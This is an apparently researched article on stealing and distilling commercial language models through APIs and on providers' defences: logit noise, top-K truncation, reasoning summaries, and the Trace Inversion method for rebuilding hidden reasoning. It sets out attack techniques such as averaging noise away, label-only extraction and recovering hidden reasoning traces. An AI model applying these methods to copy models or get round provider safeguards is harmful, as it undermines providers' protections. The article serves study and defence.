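Adding random noise to the logits hides the sudden drop in singular values that reveals the hidden dimension. But if the noise changes with every query, an attacker can average it away by repeating the same prompt. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 repeats were enough to weaken this defence.

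They instead generate the noise from the model's hidden vector and a secret key. Repeating a prompt produces the same noise and so reveals nothing new, while different prompts produce noise that looks unrelated.

The idea comes from watermarking, which slightly raises the probability of certain tokens so that a detector can later recognise the model's text. Some watermarks choose which tokens to favour based on the last few tokens of the text. Noise chosen this way wouldn't prevent extraction, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same words and receive the same noise each time. Constant noise adds at most one dimension to the outputs, so the attacker could still count the other dimensions.

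Boyle and colleagues tested their defences on Mistral-7B, an open model with 4,096 dimensions, and gave the attacker full logits for 10,000 prompts. Simple Gaussian noise on a quarter of the tokens hid the dimension but reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 57.78% to 55.28%. Stronger noise lowered the score further, to 44.75% in the worst case.

Their preferred method tries to keep the most likely tokens in the right order. It multiplies all the logits for a prompt by a random factor between 1 and 4, then applies the softplus function:

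softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x))

Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. It offers no protection alone because an attacker can reverse it. Adding the same fixed amount to a random half of the tokens wasn't enough either, as a tailored attack still estimated about 3,600 dimensions. With Gaussian noise on a quarter of the tokens, none of the attacks tested worked, and the MMLU score was 56.55%.

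Accuracy drops only slightly, but the probabilities change a lot. In the four-token example, a factor of 2 followed by softplus raises the probability of "mat" from 64% to 83%, before any noise. On Mistral-7B, the full method moved about half of the total probability from some tokens to others, compared with 14% for the simple Gaussian noise. Multiple-choice accuracy is barely affected because it depends mostly on which answer is most probable. The researchers also checked the quality of longer texts, but at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its top token. A customer who wants logprobs to judge how confident the model is would get badly distorted numbers.

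### Caliber: noise for suspect accounts

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the logits to hinder distillation rather than parameter extraction. It does this only for accounts that the provider suspects of copying the model. The provider decides how much of the model's accuracy these accounts should keep, and Caliber calculates how much noise to add.

The right amount depends on the gap between the two highest logits. In the four-token example, this gap is 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every logit would put "sofa" ahead of "mat" about 24% of the time. If the gap were 10, the same noise would almost never change their order. Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to the model's median gap, S:

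v = σ² / S²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Caliber then fits a curve to the relationship between v and accuracy:

A = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p)

A is accuracy rescaled so that 1 means the model's normal performance and 0 means guessing. The constants describe how much accuracy remains under very strong noise (c), how much noise it takes to lose half of the rest (v₅₀), and how steeply accuracy falls (p). The provider chooses A and solves for v. Across eight language models, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.4% on average and 3.4% at most.

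Wang and colleagues tested whether this protects a model from copying. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and trained smaller Qwen models, the students, on its scores for 12,042 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the students' percentage accuracy on other MMLU questions.

| Student size | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Teacher keeps 85% of its accuracy | Teacher keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
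| 0.5 billion | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| 3 billion | 64.2 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the strongest setting, the two larger students learned nothing useful. But the noise also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%, below what either of those students scored before training. If the provider wrongly suspected a customer, that customer would be paying for worse answers than a free model with 1.5 billion parameters gives. The milder setting is easier to justify, but all three students still improved under it.

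An attacker can also remove the noise by paying for repeated answers and averaging them. In a test with image classifiers, a student trained on one noisy answer per image reached 50.0% accuracy. Averaging 16 answers per image raised this to 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% it reached without the defence. When Wang and colleagues kept the noise the same for each image, as Boyle and colleagues do for each prompt, the student reached only 50.3% with 16 repeats. The attacker would then need to vary each input slightly to get fresh noise, and for a language model, paraphrasing the question may be enough.

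Wang and colleagues say Caliber makes copying more expensive but not impossible. They tested language models only on multiple-choice questions, where the scores cover a few answer letters. In free-form writing, one wrong token can affect everything after it, so the damage to a suspect account's answers could be harder to control. They advise against using Caliber in safety-critical applications and recommend that providers check whether their detector wrongly flags some groups of customers more than others.

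### What customers used the scores for

Logprobs give customers a quick measure of confidence. Microsoft offers them with some speech-transcription models for this purpose, so a customer could have a person check doubtful words. Similarly, a company that uses a language model to sort its email could accept labels with a probability above 95% and have staff review the rest, provided that the model's probabilities roughly match how often it is right.

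Without logprobs, a customer who wants to know how likely the model is to give a particular answer has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model gives a label 90% of the time, 100 repeats measure that rate with a standard error of three percentage points. A single logprob would give the rate directly. OpenAI also no longer lets customers of its newer models ask for several answers in one request, so they would have to send 100 separate requests.

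Logit bias has uses beyond blocking words and controlling the output's format. Carlini and colleagues cite research that imitated fine-tuning by shifting the model's logits as it generated text.

Providers can replace some of these functions with features they control. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, for example, makes a model follow a format the customer specifies, which covers one common reason for constraining output. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to adjust individual token probabilities, and neither would a block-list.

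### The case for keeping the leak

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider keeping logprobs and logit bias available, so that customers can use the image to detect unannounced changes to a model. In principle, customers could even use it to recognise LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a low-rank adjustment to the weights. If the provider applied LoRA to the last layer, the image would shift in a correspondingly simple way, but they haven't built an efficient test for this.

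Customers have some reason to check whether an API is serving the model they expect. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 produced outputs that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Customers of those 11 weren't getting quite the model they expected, though this doesn't prove dishonesty, because a company might compress a model to run it more cheaply.

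That audit used only samples of text, which weakens the case for logprobs somewhat. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically catch a real change about three times in four. Logprobs carry more information per query, but Zhou and colleagues note that small numerical differences between machines can interfere with tests based on them. The text test has a more serious limitation for closed models, because an auditor without the original weights can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. That can reveal a change but can't confirm which model is running.

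Providers have mostly responded by restricting API settings. Carlini and colleagues report that the usual reasons for keeping model details secret are competition and the risk that attackers could use the information. Finlayson and colleagues answer that a rival gains nothing from knowing a model's width, which seems right, but this argument doesn't cover full outputs, which make distillation more efficient. On that point, they say only that distillation was already a known threat.

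Providers could let outsiders verify how an answer was generated without exposing scores. Zhou and colleagues describe zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated an answer. It has worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof can take up to 15 minutes, which is too slow for routine use. TOPLOC, which needs less computation, records short fingerprints of the model's internal values so that a verifier can detect a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Customers can't use either method unless the provider agrees to run it.

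OpenAI has offered a much simpler signal, a code returned with each answer that identified the system's configuration. Customers could watch the code for changes, but they had to trust OpenAI to report it correctly. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated.

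## Showing only the most likely tokens

APIs usually return at most 20 logprobs per position, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the other 99,980 scores stay hidden. People hoped that hiding scores would protect a model before language-model APIs existed, and researchers first tested the idea on much simpler services.

### Services that return only a label

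Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that sort inputs into classes, such as "spam" and "not spam", and report a probability with each answer. For logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each reported probability *p* therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and constant *b*. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so eleven queries are enough to solve for all of them.

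The obvious countermeasure is to return only the class, without a probability. The researchers tried two ways around it. One, from earlier work by Lowd and Meek, changes an input gradually until the label flips, which locates a point on the boundary between two classes. The search for a tipping point with logit bias works the same way. In the other, the researchers trained a rough copy of the model, queried the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and retrained the copy on the answers.

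For two-class linear models, the second method needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Models with more classes took about 26,000 queries, roughly 100 times as many as an attacker who could see probabilities would need. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries to reach 99% agreement on realistic inputs, and choosing the queries cleverly hardly helped. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 108,200 queries would have cost less than $11.

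Tramèr and colleagues also tried rounding the probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multi-class regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. Rounding was a better defense for some decision trees, because the attacker used the exact probabilities to tell branches apart, and rounding made different branches look the same.

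By 2022, the language-model companies OpenAI and AI21 had adopted truncation anyway, returning probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) called this a rudimentary defence and complained that it made the models less transparent to honest users.

By then there was already evidence from language models that an attacker did not need the probabilities. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model published by Google. They sent the classifiers sentences from Wikipedia, altered where the task required it, and used the replies to train their own copy of BERT. They did this once with full probabilities and once with only the top label.

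| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy, full probabilities | Copy, label only | Estimated cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? (SST2) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | $62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | $388 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% | $5 |

Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding the probabilities "is not a viable defense strategy". The first two rows support them well. The third is weaker evidence, because always giving the more common answer on BoolQ scores 62.1%, so neither copy had learned much. (With 50 times as many queries, a copy trained on full probabilities reached 72.7%.)

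These classifiers also output little information beyond the label. With two classes, showing only the label hides a single number, the probability of that label. A language model computes tens of thousands of numbers for every token it writes, so the early results don't establish whether hiding them matters.

### What a short list leaves unknown

Nie and colleagues calculate exactly how uncertain a customer remains about the probability distribution at one position. They consider the set of all distributions that fit the visible scores, called the identified set, and find how far apart two of its members can be. They measure this by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' token probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

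If the API returns raw logits, the greatest possible distance is

U = (V − K)eᵗ / (Z + (V − K)eᵗ)

V is the vocabulary size, K the number of visible tokens, t the lowest visible logit, and Z the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. The hidden tokens can add at most (V − K)eᵗ to the softmax denominator, since none of them can have a logit above t.

In the example "The cat sat on the", with K = 2, the customer sees logits of 2 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa". Z is 7.389 + 2.718 = 10.107, and the two hidden tokens could add at most 2 × 2.718 = 5.437. U is therefore 5.437 / 15.544, or about 0.35. The two most distant candidates are these:

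| Token | Hidden tokens impossible | Hidden tokens as likely as "sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.731 | 0.475 |
| sofa | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| floor | 0 | 0.175 |
| moon | 0 | 0.175 |

No other pair of candidates can be further apart. "Mat" and "sofa" keep the same ratio in every candidate, so the distance between two candidates is at most the larger of their hidden totals, and U is the largest possible hidden total.

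With logprobs, the customer knows that the hidden total is 0.119, so the most distant candidates give all of it to "floor" or all of it to "moon". The distance between them is also 0.119. For a vocabulary of realistic size, the distance is normally just the hidden probability in the same way. (With K = 3 there would be only one hidden token, and the customer could calculate its probability by subtraction.)

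Nie and colleagues measured both quantities at 3,200 positions, using a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936. With 20 visible tokens, U averaged 0.908 and the hidden probability averaged 0.176. U fell slowly as the list grew, from 0.984 with five tokens to 0.809 with 100. On a small Llama model, U was 0.942 with 20 tokens.

The two figures differ so much because U allows for the worst case, in which every hidden token is as likely as the twentieth. Suppose the top token has a logit of 0 and the other 19 visible tokens each have a logit of −10, making each about 22,000 times less likely than the top one. The 151,916 hidden tokens could then also have logits of −10, and together they would add 6.9 to a softmax total that is otherwise about 1, so U is 0.87. In a real model, nearly all the hidden tokens are far less likely than the twentieth.

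APIs that report scores usually report logprobs, so 0.176 is the better guide to how much probability truncation hides from the customer in practice, and that is still a good deal. An attacker who has the teacher's base model could narrow the range further.

Both figures also assume that the withheld logits can take any values below the cut-off. But the softmax bottleneck makes the logits depend on one another, so someone who knows the last layer can calculate all the scores from a large enough subset. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested how many scores are needed on seven open models. In theory it takes one more than the hidden dimension, and recovery was exact from that point on all seven. For Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that means 4,097 scores, far more than a single list of 20 provides.

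### Matching the scores and learning the skill

A provider may know how much of a distribution is hidden without knowing how much of the model's ability a copier can still take. Nie and colleagues tested this separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters, on 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions with worked solutions. Its accuracy on 500 test questions rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. The trained model served as the teacher, and its 40.6-point gain was the skill a copier would try to take.

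The students all started from the same untuned Qwen3-0.6B. Some trained on the teacher's scores for GSM8K questions, either the top K or the complete list, without seeing its answers. Others trained on 2,000 of the teacher's worked answers, with no scores. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second teacher, trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. That training raised the share of problems the teacher solved from 2% to 29%. The table shows averages over three runs.

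| What the student learned from | Accuracy in maths | Maths skill recovered | Coding skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K scores | 8.8% | 12% | 46% |
| All scores | 26.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Written answers | 43.0% | 96% | 100% |

In maths, truncation seems to make a large difference to a student that has only scores, which recovers 12% of the skill instead of 56%. In coding it makes no difference, since the gap between 46% and 44% is smaller than the variation between runs. In both subjects, the student with plain text did best by a wide margin. Nie and colleagues suggest that a student has to see the steps of a solution to learn mathematical reasoning, while the scores for the prompt reveal more of the coding skill. This explanation fits the results, but two tasks aren't enough to test it.

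The 12% also comes from only three runs, which gave 13%, 14% and 8%. A control student trained on Wikipedia text without a teacher "recovered" 8%, so the top-K student had learned very little from its teacher. But a different student, trained on the teacher's top-K scores for Wikipedia text, recovered 28%, using a somewhat different training objective and no maths questions. The 12% therefore reflects one way of using the scores and isn't an upper limit on what a student can recover from them.

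The students trained on Wikipedia text also show that a close match to the teacher's probabilities can mean little. The researchers measured the match by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. They compared each student with the control that had no teacher.

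| Training on Wikipedia text | KL divergence from teacher | Maths skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1.037 | 8% |
| Top-K scores, simple method | 1.183 | 28% |
| Top-K scores, method that also uses the ranking | 0.414 | 7% |
| All scores | 0.032 | 15% |

The student given all the scores was by far the closest to its teacher in KL divergence but acquired only 15% of the skill. The student that recovered the most skill was further from the teacher than the control. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the simple method matching the teacher's first choice more often (81% of the time, compared with 76% for the ranking method) while distorting the unlikely tokens. A maths answer depends mainly on the first choices, but KL divergence covers the whole distribution, and it was measured here on encyclopedia prose, which requires very little arithmetic.

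The students in the first two rows of the main table had scores but no answers. An API customer who asks for logprobs gets them along with the answer, and can therefore train on the text, which gave 96% without any scores. The score-only condition isolates what the scores contribute, but a service that sells written answers can't withhold them from its customers. Nie and colleagues point out that even an API that returned only scores for the next token would leak answers, because the customer could pick a token, add it to the prompt and ask again.

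The setting also favours the copier in some ways. Teacher and student had the same size, vocabulary and starting weights, so the student only had to reproduce a small adjustment to those weights. A company that copies a commercial model usually starts from a different and smaller one. When Nie and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the 0.6-billion student, neither top-K method brought the student closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did. Having all the scores helped slightly, lowering the KL divergence from 0.559 to 0.512. They didn't measure skill in that test or in their tests on Llama models, so the percentages come only from one very small model in one family.

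Nie and colleagues' theory has a similar limit, because it covers one position at a time. The same weights produce the scores at every position, and Golowich and colleagues' work on low logit rank suggests that scores in different contexts are closely related. Queries at other positions might therefore reveal some of what is hidden at one position, which would be impossible if the positions were unrelated. Nie and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing queries to exploit this.

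### What training on a short list misses

Developers who distill their own models often choose to truncate the scores, because 150,000 numbers for every token take a lot of storage and bandwidth. In the second half of 2026, several groups studied how much this truncation harms distillation, and their results also apply to an outsider who sees only a short list of top scores.

The most common method takes the teacher's top K probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. It does the same for the student's probabilities of those tokens, then trains the student to match the teacher. In the four-token example with K = 2, the teacher's rescaled probabilities are 0.731 for "mat" and 0.269 for "sofa". Suppose a student gives "mat" 7.31%, "sofa" 2.69%, and the remaining 90% to "floor" and "moon". Its rescaled probabilities are the same as the teacher's, so the measured error is zero, even though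 the student would write "floor" or "moon" nine times out of ten.

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this holds generally. The rescaled loss depends only on the ratios between visible tokens, so it does not push the student's total probability for hidden tokens towards the teacher's. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on the top 256 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the list. The student gave them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding ordinary training on the correct next token, as most recipes do, reduced the first student's share to 5.4%.

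Huang and Wei (2026) found in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* that this can seriously damage the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. As the student gives more probability to tokens off the teacher's list, it writes them more often, which leads to partial texts on which the teacher's predictions are unreliable. Huang and Wei fix this by adding one artificial token that stands for everything off the list. In the example, the teacher's target becomes "mat" 0.644, "sofa" 0.237 and "anything else" 0.119, and the student that puts 90% on "anything else" now gets a strong correction.

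They tested three pairs of models on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, using the teacher's top 16 tokens. For comparison, they also trained students on only the teacher's logprob for each token the student had written.

| Student and teacher | One score | Top 16, rescaled | Top 16 plus "anything else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, taught by OpenThinker3-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 77.9% |
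| Llama-3.1-8B, taught by a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 43.5% | 31.3% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-30B | 83.0% | 81.8% | 83.5% |

With rescaling, sixteen scores were worse than one in all three cases. Huang and Wei saw the problem mainly when the student was much weaker than the teacher and the list had no more than about 64 tokens. A typical outsider with 20 logprobs is in that position, but can make the same repair by using the logprobs to calculate the probability of "anything else". A provider could withhold that probability by returning raw logits instead.

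A short list can also omit a token that matters. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between calling software tools and answering directly, using a separate teacher for each case. On prompts that called for a direct answer, the direct-answer teacher's top 32 tokens covered 99.99% of its probability. The token that starts a tool call was on the list for only 0.4% of those prompts, because the teacher gave it almost no probability. The student gave it a fairly high probability, and training on the list never corrected this, so the student called tools unnecessarily in 14.2% of cases.

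Adding the teacher's exact score for that one token at every position cut unnecessary calls to 3.7%. It also made the student too cautious, so the student made only 79.1% of necessary calls, down from 91.5%. Adding the score only at the start of the answer achieved little, because the student made its calls later in the text. Longer lists were a poor substitute, because even the top 256 tokens left that one out on nearly half the prompts. If the provider still offered logit bias, an outside copier who suspected such a gap could use it to fetch the missing score. Huang and Wei's extra token should catch much of the same error, because the student's excess probability on the missing token would show up in its total for "anything else".

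Other results suggest that truncation often does little to hinder distillation. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) stored the top 100 scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher for a set of existing texts and trained a 3.2-billion-parameter student on them. Its training loss was almost identical to that of a student trained on the full distribution. The researchers didn't rescale the probabilities, so the loss still penalised the student for putting too much probability on hidden tokens. However, training loss only indirectly measures what a student can do, and 100 scores is five times as many as OpenAI offers.

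Whether the student trains on existing texts or on text it writes itself may explain much of the disagreement. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small Qwen3 student on existing texts, lengthening the list from 64 to 1,024 tokens lowered its KL divergence from the teacher only from 0.825 to 0.731. With two of the five teachers, students that used the top 1,024 tokens even predicted new text slightly better than students that used the full distribution. When the student wrote the text, a list of 100 tokens was nearly as good as the full distribution where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token (0.45 against 0.42), but far worse where the teacher was unsure (4.03 against 0.59).

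Missing scores matter least when a customer trains on existing texts, such as answers collected from the model. On-policy distillation is harder through a commercial API in any case, because the copier needs scores for text that the student wrote. If the API doesn't return logprobs for prompt tokens, the copier would have to send each partial text as a separate query, so 1,000 tokens would take about 1,000 queries.

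Truncation may not filter out traits that the teacher's owner never meant to pass on. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a small model a preference for bears and used it to score text that a student had written, after removing any text that mentioned bears. The student's preference for bears also increased. Keeping only the teacher's top-ranked tokens could strengthen the effect, which was greatest with lists of 5 to 30 tokens. One reason is that the teacher ranked bear-related words among its top ten over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even in unrelated text. Removing animal names from the scores eliminated most of the effect. The models had 160 million parameters, and the preference was harmless. But the researchers also passed on preferences through number sequences that the teacher had written, without any scores,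 and in some cases to students from a different model family.

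## Shortening answers and hiding the reasoning

A provider that returns no scores still has to return text, and in Nie and colleagues' maths experiment, a student model trained on the written answers alone reached 96% of the teacher's skill. To make this kind of copying harder, the provider has to shorten the answers or remove or rewrite the reasoning in them, which also changes what honest customers receive.

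### DistillGuard's nine defences

Jiang compared several such changes. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. Jiang saved the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts (3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general instructions), applied each defence to that same set of answers, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each result.

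Three of the nine defences use a second model to paraphrase the answers, lightly or heavily. Three others poison the data by replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The last three either cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens or delete the reasoning and leave only the final answer.

Jiang scores each defence on two measures. Distillation effectiveness (DE) is the share of its score that the student keeps:

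DE = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

Distillation cost (DC) is how much worse the service becomes for its customers:

DC = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

An ideal defence would have a low DE and a DC of 0. With the 512-token cap, the student scored 64.4% in maths instead of 67.8%, which gives a DE of 0.95. The teacher's maths score fell by 13%, which gives a DC of 0.13.

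The table shows the students' results on MATH-500 (competition maths), HumanEval+ (164 Python problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations, which another model marks out of 10). The last column is the average DC across the three benchmarks.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 0.030 |
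| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 0.052 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.311 |
| 512-token cap | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.046 |
| 1,024-token cap | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 0.014 |

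Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that these defences are less effective for code because a program already contains the logic of its solution. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because, with 500 maths questions, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the 512-token cap is any better than light paraphrasing.

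The 512-token cap harmed customers more than it harmed the copier. Customers need the end of a long solution, where the answer is, but a student model can still learn from the first 512 tokens. A copier could also get the rest by paying for another request and asking the model to continue from where it stopped.

Short caps suit reasoning models even less. On OpenAI's reasoning models, hidden reasoning counts toward the output limit that customers can set. If the limit is too low, the model can use it up before writing any visible text, and the customer still pays. OpenAI recommends starting with at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. A provider that wanted to hinder copying would have to cap the visible answer separately.

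The maths results have a more basic problem. DE compares each student with one trained on unedited answers, rather than with the student before any training. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.2% on the same benchmark. The test conditions may have differed from Jiang's, but the comparison suggests that training on the unedited answers (67.8%) did not improve the student's maths. If so, paraphrasing and length caps had no gain to block, and a DE near 1 is weak evidence that they fail.

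### The teacher's drop from 78.4% to 12.6%

Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.839. Jiang concludes that the defence works by removing something customers need as much as copiers do.

This drop is odd because the defence deletes the steps only after the teacher has written its full answer. If the final "42" survives, a grader that checks only the final answer should give the same mark. A score of 12.6% suggests that the deletion often removed or garbled the answer too, or left it in a form that the grader couldn't parse. Many of the student's training examples would then also have been damaged, which could explain part of its fall to 31.4%. Alternatively, the teacher may have had to answer without working when Jiang measured its accuracy. The score would then be lower because the teacher couldn't reason, not because its reasoning was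 hidden.

Either way, the loss of accuracy doesn't apply to commercial services that let a model reason in full and then hide the reasoning, because the model still benefits from it. Customers do lose the chance to check how the model reached its answer, which DC doesn't measure.

The protection doesn't fully carry over to commercial models either. Jiang turned off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the deleted steps came from the visible answer. Commercial models often leave such steps in their answers. Zhang and colleagues show how GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, replied to a problem about vectors. The long working is hidden, but the answer still includes a short derivation with each equation written out. A copier who collects such answers has much more to train on than Jiang's student did.

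### How providers hide reasoning in 2026

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic had warned in a post about visible reasoning that attackers might use it to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. In the same post, the company also said that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in their reasoning, so even the full text was an unreliable guide to why a model answered as it did.

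The three largest American providers describe similar arrangements in their current documentation. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Some Claude models may also refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on most recent Claude models they have to ask for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's documentation also describe summaries as optional and off by default. OpenAI may require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models.

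All three companies charge for the full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues estimated the length of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from the token counts that OpenAI bills for. The median summary was about 592 tokens, and the reasoning was typically about 4.2 times as long as its summary. A typical customer therefore pays for roughly 2,500 tokens of reasoning per answer but can read, at most, the summary.

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse". In its help page *Preserved thinking*, it shares the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a copy can lack the original's safeguards, and adds that distillers especially want the model's reasoning. Google reports that attackers have tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Privacy is another reason to hide reasoning, because it can contain personal information that a customer might share without noticing.

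In mid-2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). They disclosed the weakness responsibly and proposed fixes.

Protecting hidden reasoning can also inconvenience customers who never wanted to see it. Anthropic now restricts how customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation if they want the model to keep using its previous reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Developers may have to change programs that condense old messages, insert reminders or swap tools during a conversation. They can discard the reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that the model may then generate significantly more tokens, which customers pay for. OpenAI also discards saved reasoning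 in some cases, such as when a conversation moves to another organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from answers and summaries

A copier doesn't need the original reasoning if they can produce a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Trace Inversion, which has three steps:

1. They give 10,000 questions to an open model that shows its reasoning, and have another model summarise that reasoning in the style of the commercial service. They then train an inverter, a model that takes a question, an answer and a summary and writes out the full reasoning.
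2. They send 10,000 different questions to the commercial model and run its answers and summaries through the inverter.
3. They train a student on the questions, the reconstructed reasoning and the commercial model's answers.

They first tested this on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, so they could compare the reconstruction with the real reasoning. An inverter trained on a much weaker model produced text 81% as long as R1's. The text's word overlap with the original scored 53 out of 100, compared with 35 when they prompted an ordinary model without training it. The resemblance is loose, since two solutions to the same problem share many words anyway and word overlap doesn't show whether the steps are the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy matters little if the text teaches the student model to reason.

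Their main test was against GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives the students' percentage scores on MATH500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Small R1" is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
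| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Reconstruction, inverter trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Same inverter method, no summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Reconstruction, inverter trained on small R1 | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
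| Small R1's own reasoning and answers | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

Hiding the reasoning protects against the simplest form of copying. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers made both students worse, and adding its reasoning summaries made Qwen much worse still. A summary mostly describes what the model is going to do ("first, I'll compute..."), so Qwen may have learned to describe a calculation without doing it.

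Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. But 76.0% is only 4.8 points above the untrained student's score. Qwen scored 72.2% when trained on R1's freely available reasoning, without GPT-5.4 mini, and the 3.8-point difference could be chance. On JEEBench the two Qwen students tied, and Llama improved more with R1's reasoning on both tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a copier who has R1 gains little from the commercial model.

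The inverter trained on small R1 is a better test because the commercial model is then much stronger than any model the copier has. Qwen scored 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench with the reconstructed reasoning than with small R1's own reasoning. Llama gained about 5 points on JEEBench and nothing on MATH500. The commercial answers therefore added something the copier lacked, though Qwen ended up only 2 to 3 points above its untrained scores.

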